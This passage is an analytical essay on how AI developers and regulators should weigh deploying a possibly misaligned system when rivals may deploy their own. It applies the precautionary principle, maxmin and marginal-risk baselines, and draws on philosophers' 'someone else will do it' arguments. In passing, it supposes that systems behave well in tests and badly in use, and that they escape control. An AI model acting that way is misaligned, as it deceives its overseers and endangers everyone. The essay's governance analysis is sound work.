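The weak version mostly rules out lack of proof as an excuse. A developer can't dismiss the danger from its own system just because nobody has proved the system misaligned, or the danger from a rival just because nobody has proved that the rival will deploy. But the weak version doesn't help the developer choose between the two dangers.

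### Running the strong version twice

The catastrophe version of the precautionary principle rules out deployment if the developer considers only its own system. The system might behave well in tests and badly in use, and that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

The same version also rules out holding back. If the developer doesn't deploy, a rival may deploy a misaligned system that the developer's own system would have kept out or made harmless, and that mechanism is plausible too. A limited release isn't obviously permitted either, because it could carry some of both dangers.

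One could reply that holding back is not an activity. Many people think the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it, and some defenders of the principle rely on this distinction. Steel objects that the principle is mainly meant to justify regulations, and that a government acts when it regulates. This objection has less force against a company that simply doesn't deploy. Such a company could, without contradiction, hold back and regard the rival's deployment as the rival's responsibility. But it would then care who causes a catastrophe, whereas in the six-state table every catastrophe scores −100 regardless of who causes it.

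### Sunstein's paralysis objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives guidance because they apply it to only some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing out on a gain.

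Two people can therefore apply the principle sincerely and reach opposite conclusions. A researcher who has spent months looking for deception in the company's own model will probably think of that model first, while an official who follows Chinese military programmes will probably think of those. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also appeals to caution, but with delay as the danger, when he says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson).

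Some defenders reply that each use of the principle concerns one particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the risk of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect of a decision. A developer who adopted the defenders' reply would, in effect, remove the rival from the list of states.

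### Is the evidence for both dangers equally good?

Another reply is to set a minimum standard of evidence. Hopster reports that scholars agree the principle should apply only to threats that are realistic possibilities, though they disagree about almost everything else in it. Steel accepts such thresholds but doesn't think they solve the problem, because the harm from a precaution may meet the same standard as the harm it prevents.

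In arguments about rivals, people often assume that the rival's system *will* be catastrophic but accept only that "ours *may* be". If a possible catastrophe is enough reason for precaution with one system, it should be enough with the other.

Showing that holding back is dangerous still requires more evidence than showing that deploying is. Deploying can cause a catastrophe only if the developer's system is dangerously misaligned. Holding back can cause a catastrophe that deploying would have prevented, but only if a rival's system is dangerously misaligned, the rival is able and willing to deploy it, and the developer's own deployment could stop the rival or make its system harmless. The evidence of misalignment is probably similar in both cases, but the last condition has the weakest support.

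The answer depends on how much evidence the principle's knowledge condition requires. If the condition requires only a mechanism that nobody can rule out, the principle forbids both deploying and holding back. If it requires some positive evidence for each step, the principle may forbid deploying and allow holding back. If it requires strong evidence of a coming catastrophe, the principle probably forbids neither, because the evidence about the developer's own system is also indirect.

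The earlier illustrative probabilities show the same pattern. The developer's system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, the rival's has a 40% chance, and the rival is 90% likely to deploy if the developer holds back. If the developer's deployment never prompts the rival to deploy when it otherwise wouldn't have, deploying has a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe that holding back would have avoided. If the developer's deployment lowers the rival's chance of deploying to 20%, holding back has a 22.4% chance of allowing a catastrophe that deploying would have avoided. With a threshold of 10%, the principle then forbids both deploying and holding back. If the rival's chance of deploying falls only to 70%, holding back has only a 6.4% chance of allowing such a catastrophe, and the principle forbids only deploying.

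A developer usually knows much less about its rival's system than about its own. Under a lenient standard, this ignorance makes the rival's system look more dangerous, because the developer can rule out so little, while under a demanding standard it makes that system look less dangerous.

### Comparing likelihoods instead

The developer could avoid a fixed threshold by asking which option is more likely to end in catastrophe. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated such a rule. If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, the chooser should prefer the other. Peterson proved that this rule conflicts with several other conditions on rational choice. His objection differs from Sunstein's, because the rule doesn't forbid every option.

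Boyer-Kassem rejects some of Peterson's premises and objects that his rule covers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose deploying has a 12% chance of catastrophe and would keep ten rivals out. If the developer holds back, each rival has a 4% chance of being the one that causes a catastrophe. Under Peterson's rule, the developer compares 12% with 4% and should hold back, although the total risk of holding back is 40%. If the developer describes the ten rivals as a single threat, the same rule favors deploying. Boyer-Kassem concludes that a sound version of the rule should take all the fatal outcomes into account, and conjectures that such a rule could be coherent.

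### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel's solution is to accept a precaution only if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Among the precautions that meet this condition, the decision-maker should prefer those with smaller downsides.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes how this works for climate policy. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, which Steel considers catastrophic. An effective carbon tax would reduce global output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which Steel does not consider catastrophic. A version of the precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also ruling it out.

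If there is only one developer, the catastrophe version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend holding back from deployment, because holding back only means losing a benefit. With a rival, holding back could lead to another catastrophe, so this version cannot consistently recommend it. It cannot consistently recommend deploying first either, because the developer's own system might be misaligned. Steel similarly argues that if no version of the principle can consistently recommend pre-emptive war in a given situation, the principle cannot justify it there.

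Steel allows the decision-maker to adjust the parts of the principle. A developer could justify deploying first by requiring documented signs of dangerous misalignment and finding them only in the rival's system. But this would require evidence that the systems differ, and passing tests is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Such a demanding standard also conflicts with Steel's most basic requirement, that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason not to act against serious threats.

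Choosing a different precaution seems more promising. If every rival is seven months behind, a three-month delay for more testing passes Steel's test, even though an indefinite pause does not. But a leading American company may have much closer competitors, so even three months could be too long to wait alone.

The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe, which the review criticises Steel for leaving vague. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Almost any delay fails the test if losing ground counts as a catastrophe. If it is only a serious loss, the critics must also argue that the competitor's lead would end in catastrophe.

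### Can one developer secure an acceptable minimum?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps the precautionary principle from ruling out every option by restricting it to cases where the threats are realistic and Rawls's conditions for maximin hold. One of those conditions is that the chooser can secure an acceptable minimum and cares little about gains above it.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) repeats Gardiner's example, in which option A gets you either $100 or shot, and option B gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks sensible because it guarantees that you won't be shot. The example resembles the position of a developer with a rival if a stranger may shoot you when you choose B. The worst outcome is then the same under both options, and giving up the extra $50 no longer guarantees your safety.

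When a single developer faces a dangerous rival, the worst outcome of holding back in the six-state table is −100, so the developer cannot guarantee an acceptable minimum for the world. Gardiner's restricted principle therefore doesn't apply, and it supports neither holding back nor deploying.

A developer that holds back can still guarantee that its own system will not be deployed and cause a catastrophe. That matters to a company that puts special weight on not causing harm, but it does not guarantee that the world will be safe. Holding back can also guarantee a minimum outcome for the world, but only while no rival could deploy a dangerous system.

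Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. If a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, it is the right choice under many decision rules, so the example gives little guidance for harder cases.

### When does Sunstein accept maxmin?

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule bad for regulation in general but attractive in four circumstances. In two of these, the worst case is so bad or so likely that ordinary cost–benefit analysis might also favour eliminating it. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are more probable than usual.

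Sunstein later gives a more practical test for when to use maxmin under Knightian uncertainty. The rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not involve very large losses. Suppose one option leads to 10 or −5 and another to 15 or −6. The first is the maxmin choice, but it is a poor one if the extra loss of 1 hardly matters and the extra gain of 5 matters a lot. If the extra loss is a matter of life and death, maxmin is much more attractive.

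The single developer's choice fits these conditions fairly well. Holding back improves the worst case from −100 to 0 and gives up a gain of only 10. If the gain were 1,000, holding back would still be the maxmin choice, but Sunstein might not recommend it. He warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI could also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

With a rival, deploying and holding back have equally bad worst cases, so the main reason for using maxmin disappears. Sunstein suggests that if two options both have a bad downside, the chooser should favour the one with a terrific upside over the one with a decent upside. Taken literally, his suggestion favours deploying, whose best outcome in the six-state table is 10, compared with 4 for holding back. But the suggestion has the same weakness as min-then-max, because it ignores the two states in which only deploying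 leads to catastrophe. Sunstein also identifies a serious problem for maxmin when eliminating one worst case creates other uncertain risks, as it does here.

### Why a regulator has a different choice

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, uses maxmin to argue for regulating AI. Tokson argues that governments already act on risks they can only estimate, such as climate change and pandemics, and so rejects critics' claim that governments should ignore catastrophic AI risks because nobody can calculate them. Tokson also cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Maxmin favours a policy that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe over waiting for better numbers. One example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of leading models.

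Tokson addresses governments, which can bind several companies at once, whereas a company that holds back leaves its competitors free to deploy. The University of Chicago reports that its researchers have modelled firms that would prefer a slower, safer race but find it difficult to slow down alone. A government can remove that difficulty for the companies it regulates.

Suppose that two companies in one country could each deploy a misaligned system. The floors, using the same payoffs as before, are:

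| Decision | No foreign rival | Foreign rival may deploy |
|---|---|---|
| One company holds back alone | −100 | −100 |
| The regulator lets both companies deploy | −100 | −100 |
| The regulator holds both companies back | 0 | −100 |

If there is no foreign rival, the regulator can guarantee a better worst case than either company could alone. Maxmin then favours holding both companies back, and so does Gardiner's principle if the regulator cares little about the lost benefits. If a foreign rival may deploy a misaligned system, the worst case is again equally bad whether or not the regulator holds the companies back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to cut safety, but says this is hard to achieve beyond a single state. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that each fear the other will press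 ahead, suggests that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Tokson's 2024 article does not discuss foreign rivals. Arbel and Tokson took up the objection about foreign rivals in 2026 and asked for the same cost–benefit analysis that other technologies receive. That analysis is easier to apply than maxmin when no policy has a better worst case than the others.

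A regulator can still reduce the risk much more than one company can. Suppose there are three domestic developers and one foreign developer, each with an independent 10% chance of deploying a misaligned system. The total risk is about 34%. If one domestic company holds back, the risk falls to 27%. If the regulator stops all three from deploying, it falls to 10%. Maxmin gives this improvement no weight because a catastrophe remains possible. But if all four systems share the same flaw and the foreign developer deploys whatever happens, the risk stays at 10% under every policy.

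The regulator also has more time if the best foreign systems are months behind. A three-month delay that covers every domestic developer can then pass Steel's consistency test even if the same delay by one company would not, as long as the less capable foreign systems cannot cause a catastrophe during those months.

### Weighing the two possible mistakes

Critics of precaution sometimes propose an innovation principle instead. A European industry group has promoted a version since 2013 that calls on governments to fully assess how a proposed regulation would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require a regulator to count the losses from wrongly stopping a technology and from wrongly allowing it. The strong forms conflict because each treats a different one of these losses as too great for any benefit to outweigh.

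Kaivanto's model comes from signal detection theory, which studies how to make decisions from imperfect tests. Applied to alignment, it tells the regulator to stop a system if the test results are at least *ℓ* times as likely to come from a misaligned system as from an aligned one, where

$$\ell=\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{C(\text{stop aligned})-C(\text{allow aligned})}{C(\text{allow misaligned})-C(\text{stop misaligned})}$$

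and *C* is the cost of each decision. When *ℓ* is extremely low, almost any result justifies stopping the system, and when it is extremely high, almost any result justifies allowing it. In between, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

Any danger that the precaution creates counts against stopping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, and stopping an aligned system loses 10 units of benefit. A foreign rival's deployment adds 30 units of expected harm unless the domestic system causes a catastrophe anyway.

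| | No rival | Rival deploys only if the regulator stops the system | Rival deploys either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping an aligned system | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of allowing an aligned system | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Cost of allowing a misaligned system | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of stopping a misaligned system | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Threshold *ℓ*** | **0.4** | **2.3** | **0.57** |

If the tests cannot distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones, every result is equally likely from either, so a regulator that must choose between stopping and allowing a system should stop it when *ℓ* is below 1 and allow it when *ℓ* is above 1. With these numbers, the regulator should stop the system if there is no rival or if the rival will deploy either way. It should allow the system only if doing so would keep the rival from deploying.

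The method requires probabilities that a regulator under Knightian uncertainty does not have. Kaivanto also expects interest groups to dispute the costs. He doubts that anyone can list all the costs of general-purpose AI models, because the models have too many possible uses.

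## How does the choice of baseline change the verdict?

A baseline is the scenario against which someone measures an option's risk or harm. Two people who agree about every probability can still reach opposite verdicts if they use different baselines. In the regulator's example, the system and its tests stayed the same, but the threshold for stopping the system rose from 0.4 to 2.3 because the baseline changed from nobody deploying to a rival deploying.

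### Does maxmin need a baseline?

Maxmin doesn't need a baseline. It compares the values of whole outcomes, such as −100 for a catastrophe and 10 for a success, and subtracting the same number from every value would not change the choice. But a rule such as "do not add to the risk of catastrophe" needs a baseline, because a developer can't tell how much risk it has added without knowing what the risk would have been otherwise.

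A baseline can still enter maxmin if the developer scores changes instead of outcomes. Suppose the developer scores each option in the six-state table by how much better or worse the world would be than if it refrained. Refraining then scores 0 in every state, and deploying scores −104 at worst, in the state where the candidate is misaligned and the rival's system is aligned. A developer that has already announced a launch might instead treat deploying as the baseline. Deploying then scores 0 in every state, and refraining scores −10 at worst.

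| What the developer scores | Floor for deploying | Floor for refraining | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | −100 | −100 | Tie |
| Changes compared with refraining | −104 | 0 | Refrain |
| Changes compared with deploying | 0 | −10 | Deploy |

If we apply maxmin to changes from a baseline, it favours whichever option is the baseline, unless the other option is at least as good in every state. This is a good reason to apply maxmin only to outcomes.

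The baseline also depends on which of the rival's moves the developer takes as given. If the developer assumes the rival will stay out, the floors in the six-state table are −100 for deploying and 0 for refraining, so it refrains. If it assumes the rival will deploy something, deploying and refraining tie again. If it knows that its own candidate is aligned and the rival's is not, and assumes the rival will deploy only if the developer refrains, it deploys. An executive who tells a meeting to assume the rival will launch in March has therefore settled part of the decision before anyone mentions a decision rule.

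### Absolute and marginal risk

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk, and marginal risk as the difference in risk from a baseline. The baselines it lists for AI include human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

Other industries also make such comparisons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system may not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. But new transport equipment often replaces old equipment, so the two risks aren't added together, whereas a new AI system usually runs alongside its rivals. GAMAB also uses the state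 of the art as its standard, not the most careless competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

For misalignment, absolute and marginal risk differ only when the baseline includes other AI systems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how likely a harm such as a cyberattack is without language models and then how much the models add, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such starting point. A world without advanced AI contains no misaligned AI, so a system's marginal risk of a misalignment catastrophe, measured against that world, equals its absolute risk.

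### Four standards, one example

A developer facing a rival could judge its own deployment by any of four standards:

- Compare it with a world in which nobody deploys, so that the rival's system doesn't count.
- Compare it with a world in which the rival deploys and the developer does not.
- Ask what would happen if everyone followed the rule that the developer follows.
- Apply a fixed ceiling to the system's absolute risk, whatever others do.

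Suppose the developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 10% chance, and the two are independent. If both deploy, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the total risk is 14.5%. That is 4.5 percentage points higher than if only the rival deployed. If the developer's system replaces the rival's, the risk falls from 10% to 5%.

For the third standard, let the rule be "deploy if you expect a rival to". The fourth uses a ceiling of 1%.

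| Standard | If the rival deploys too | If the developer's system replaces the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys | Adds 5 points: refrain | Adds 5 points: refrain |
| Rival deploys, developer does not | Adds 4.5 points: refrain | Removes 5 points: deploy |
| Everyone follows the same rule | 14.5% if both follow it, 0% if both refrain: refrain | 5% or 10%, depending on who goes first, 0% if both refrain: refrain |
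| Ceiling of 1% | 5% is too high: refrain | 5% is too high: refrain |

Only the second standard ever permits the developer to deploy, and only if its system prevents the rival's from being deployed. Read strictly, the first standard is unworkable, because it forbids a system with even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. A fixed ceiling is in effect the first standard with a small allowance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives examples from other industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. A 1% limit on the chance of global catastrophe would be very lax by comparison.

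The ceiling has to apply to the developer's own system. If it covered the world's total risk and the rival were going to deploy anyway, even refraining would exceed the ceiling, because a 10% risk would remain. The rule would then forbid every option, as the strong precautionary principle did.

Under the second standard, an allowance makes a developer's system easier to approve when a rival's system is more dangerous, even though the developer's system is unchanged. Suppose a rule permits deployments that add less than 5 points of risk. The developer's system fails if nobody else deploys, because it adds exactly 5 points, but passes beside the rival's, because it then adds only 4.5. In general, a system with risk *p* adds *p*(1 − *r*) beside a rival's system with risk *r*. The developer's system would therefore add 2.5 points if the rival's risk were 50%, and half a point if it were 90%.

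The formula also casts doubt on a common reason for preferring marginal risk, which Williams and colleagues consider generally easier to measure than absolute risk. To work out *p*(1 − *r*), a developer needs to know both its own system's absolute risk and the rival's, and it usually knows less about the rival's. Marginal risk does seem easier to measure for many kinds of misuse, since researchers can test whether people plan an attack better with a model than with a search engine.

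### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

Marginal risk became prominent in a debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much these models add to the risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. For example, a language model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so does the internet. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues were following the recommendation of an earlier policy brief.

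The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Their preliminary analyses found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. Open models added considerable risk in sexual images made without consent, since users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person.

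The American government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, adopted the marginal-risk approach in 2024 to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It did not yet find enough evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but it did not rule out future ones. The following January, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged in marginal terms.

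That history matters because the original question was about fairness between two ways of releasing a model, which is different from whether a developer may deploy a possibly misaligned system beside a rival's. NTIA itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another one. Kapoor and colleagues set AI takeover aside and said their framework was not a complete guide to release decisions because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unknown dangers.

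The reasoning also applies less well to misalignment than to misuse. A terrorist who already has one suitable model may gain little from a second. Williams and colleagues point out that even in this case, the total risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining the two. However, a second misaligned system can cause a catastrophe without a terrorist choosing to use it. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping control, two could double that chance, and that escaped models might also make each other worse.

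There are objections even within the debate on open models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a company can withdraw a closed model quickly but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If each open release is the baseline for the next, the baseline can only rise. The paper warns that risk could grow exponentially. If each release were allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, for example, the risk could more than double after eight releases. A limit in percentage points would at least prevent this compounding. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms for the related reason that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

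*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal when an open model merely repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow, it says, because users can later strip out a model's protections. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

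### How small additions become a large total

Suppose five developers each deploy a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Yet each developer, taking the other four as given, adds only 0.95⁴ × 5%, or about 4.1 points. The same calculation for developers that deploy one after another gives:

| Systems deployed | Total risk | Added by the latest system |
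|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 9.8% | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 14.3% | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 18.5% | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 64.2% | 1.9 points |

The twentieth developer can truthfully report the smallest added risk, even though catastrophe is more likely than not. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each new model may look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

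*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter of machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger, points out that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each release by releasing more often and changing less each time. A 10-point increase in risk can then be split across ten releases that add 1 point each. The post also notes that if each company has a monthly allowance for added risk, the total grows with the number of companies, so ten companies adding 1 point each add about 10 together.

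The post's author first estimated that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with a counterexample in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and whoever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having aligned it. The overall chance of doom is 89.3%, against 86.4% with two developers, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points. The author accepted the correction. With a single developer the chance would already be 72%, so later developers can look almost harmless if judged only by the risk they add.

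If all the systems share one flaw, later developers add no risk by deploying. Suppose there is a 5% chance that every system has the flaw. The total risk is then 5% whether one developer deploys or five do, so each of the five adds nothing if the other four deploy anyway.

A fixed ceiling avoids some of this, but only if someone adjusts it for the number of developers. Five systems that each just meet a 1% ceiling create a total risk of 4.9%. To keep the total at 1%, each would have to stay at about 0.2%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar adjustment for American rocket launches. Regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the overall level about the same. But one regulator oversaw all three limits, while no authority yet divides a worldwide limit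 among AI developers.

### When each developer cites the others

The risk each of the five developers adds depends on what it expects the other four to do. Suppose all five follow the rule that permits deployments adding less than 5 points. If each expects none of the others to deploy, each would add exactly 5 points, so all five refrain and the risk is zero. If each expects the other four to deploy, each adds about 4.1 points, so all five deploy and the risk is 22.6%. The systems, the probabilities and the rule are the same in both cases, and every developer's forecast turns out to be correct.

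*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the systems they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In RAND's race, both countries wanted to come out ahead, but this way of counting can lead to recklessness even if no company wants that.

One remedy is to count only systems that others have already deployed. The first developer would then have to compare its system with a world in which nobody deploys, and the system would fail the test. But if one developer ignored the rule, it would no longer stop the others, because once one system is in use, the next adds only 4.75 points. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom in which the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry. They distinguish it from a "boiling frog" effect, in which many small increases, each defensible alone,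 accumulate without anyone noticing. Several companies' safety policies now allow for comparisons with competitors' models, so this circular reasoning could affect real decisions.

The third standard is meant to prevent circular reasoning, since a developer can't recommend that everyone deploy because everyone else will. Remmelt (2026), in *If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?*, presents this as a puzzle for the head of a company, who believes that reckless rivals will keep going if it pauses, but will learn from its progress and catch up faster if it continues. The company wants a policy that it can both follow and lobby other companies to adopt. "Stay ahead of the reckless ones" is hard to recommend to everybody, because each company can regard itself as the responsible one.

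However, the answer depends on how the developer words its rule. If both developers follow "Deploy if you expect a rival to", the risk is 14.5%. If both follow "Deploy if your system's risk is at most 5%", the developer deploys and the rival does not, so the risk is 5%. Both rules describe the same act by the developer. A standard that assumes universal compliance also leaves open what to do when others don't follow the rule.

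### George and the keener chemist

Is it acceptable to deploy a dangerous system because somebody else would otherwise do something as bad or worse? Philosophers have debated a closely related question for half a century.

In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who has a family, badly needs work, and opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more zealously. If only consequences matter, George should take the job, since doing so would support his family and slow the weapons' development.

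Bernard Williams doubted that this was the right answer. The calculation makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. It also treats the convictions on which he has built his life as one more consideration that can be outweighed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. It would therefore be odd to draw a general rule for AI developers from George's case. A company also doesn't have a conscience in quite the way George does, although its employees do.

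The excuse is also stronger in George's case than in most developers' situations. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the keener chemist out by taking it, just as the developer's system replaces the rival's in the right-hand column of the table. Usually the rival deploys as well, as if the laboratory had hired both chemists. George would then be adding to the weapons research, and his effect on the research would give even a strict consequentialist no reason to want him there.

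The verdict also depends on how much worse the alternative is. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, describes Bernard Williams's other famous example, in which a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim shoots one of them. Many people who would let George refuse find it much harder to say that Jim should refuse. A developer whose system had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and would certainly replace one with a 10% chance, would be closer to Jim's position than to George's.

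### Glover on "it makes no difference"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). The paper begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says that if he doesn't do it, someone else will.

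As Pomona College explains, Glover accepts the principle behind the excuse, which is that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference to the consequences. But he thinks people often misjudge whether it does. One mistake is a "size illusion", in which a donation seems pointless because it won't end a famine, even though it may save somebody's life. The same illusion can make the developer's 4.5 points look modest beside a total of 14.5%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, 4.5 points amount to 360 million deaths on average.

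Another mistake is to ignore contributions that are too small to notice. Glover imagines a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every plate. No villager would miss one bean, but together the bandits leave the whole village hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm equal to one villager's lunch. Dividing the 22.6% equally among the five developers gives each about 4.5 points instead of 4.1, a small change. The change is bigger if the five systems share one flaw, because each developer's share is then 1 point instead of zero.

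It isn't clear that Glover would apply the principle to a shared flaw, though. He distinguishes harms that build up gradually from outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections, where extra votes make no difference once a candidate has won. Human extinction is more like an election, because if one misaligned system is enough to cause it, a second doesn't change the outcome.

Two of Glover's other points count against using the rival's deployment as a general excuse. First, some acts start a spiral, as when voters abandon a losing party and so make it lose by more. A deployment that seems to make no difference today may also start a spiral if it leads other developers to hurry. Second, Glover worries that if people believed the excuse, they would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments. He therefore considers whether the few who could apply such a principle properly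 should keep it secret. A company that publishes its safety policy, or wants regulators to accept it, can't keep its principle secret from competitors.

Glover is not much persuaded by the question "what if everyone did it?", because the answer depends on how we describe "it". The same act could be described as telling a lie or as telling a lie to prevent a murder. The third standard has the same weakness, as the two wordings of the developer's rule showed.

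### Harms with several sufficient causes

Lawyers often test whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without the act. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. In the example, there is a 0.5% chance that both systems are misaligned. If both then cause a catastrophe, each developer can correctly say that it would have happened anyway. Compared with the risk if only the other deployed, the developer adds 4.5 percentage points to the total risk and the rival adds 9.5. These sum to 14 points, but the total risk is 14.5%, so the comparison attributes the remaining half point to neither developer.

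Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Precautions at any one mine alone would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts would still hold all five mines liable.

This is a good reason not to excuse a developer after the harm is done, but it is less helpful beforehand. A court can divide the blame fairly among several companies without deciding whether one company's restraint would have saved anyone, but a developer has to ask that question before it deploys.

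### Caring about what actually happens

Defenders of the second standard can argue that the other three ignore real consequences. When the developer's system would replace the rival's, the developer must refrain under all three, and the world then faces a risk of 10% instead of 5%. The people who would die in the additional catastrophes would gain nothing from the developer's not having caused them. One commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, who declines to defend the argument for Anthropic's existence, still thinks developers reason this way. On this account, they believe their own contribution improves the odds of a good future, and they aren't excusing a small harm. The author replied that the target was the adoption of marginal risk as an official concept, not particular people's reasons.

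Both could be right. A developer that cares about what happens can compare the total risk if it deploys with the total risk if it refrains. When the rival deploys too, the figures are 14.5% and 10%, so the developer refrains. When its own system replaces the rival's, they are 5% and 10%, so it deploys. This comparison needs no baseline, because subtracting 10 points from both figures doesn't change which is lower. It gives the same verdicts as the second standard with no allowance. Most of the trouble with that standard comes from treating a small addition as zero, or treating the rival's deployment as certain when it isn't.

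*marginal risk is bs* also objects that the concept is anti-cooperative, since developers should be coordinating so that nobody builds a system with an unacceptable risk. Comparing totals doesn't answer this objection if the developer considers only its own two options. If it held back and could persuade the rival to do the same, the total risk would be zero rather than 5% or 10%.

If that isn't possible, and the rival is certain to deploy when the developer refrains, the pre-emption threshold applies. With these risks, deploying lowers the danger only if it has more than about a 47% chance of preventing the rival from deploying. The developer would need evidence that the chance is that high, and none of the recent releases discussed earlier prevented a rival from deploying.

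## Which baselines do AI companies' safety policies use?

Since 2023, leading AI companies have published policies that set out when they will hold back a dangerous system. Every such policy has a baseline, even if the company doesn't use the word. A company can promise to keep risk below a fixed level regardless of what rivals do, or it can allow itself to drop that promise when a rival is careless, which makes the rival's conduct the baseline. Anthropic's policy began close to a fixed level and has moved away from it in steps.

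### Anthropic's ceiling and its exceptions

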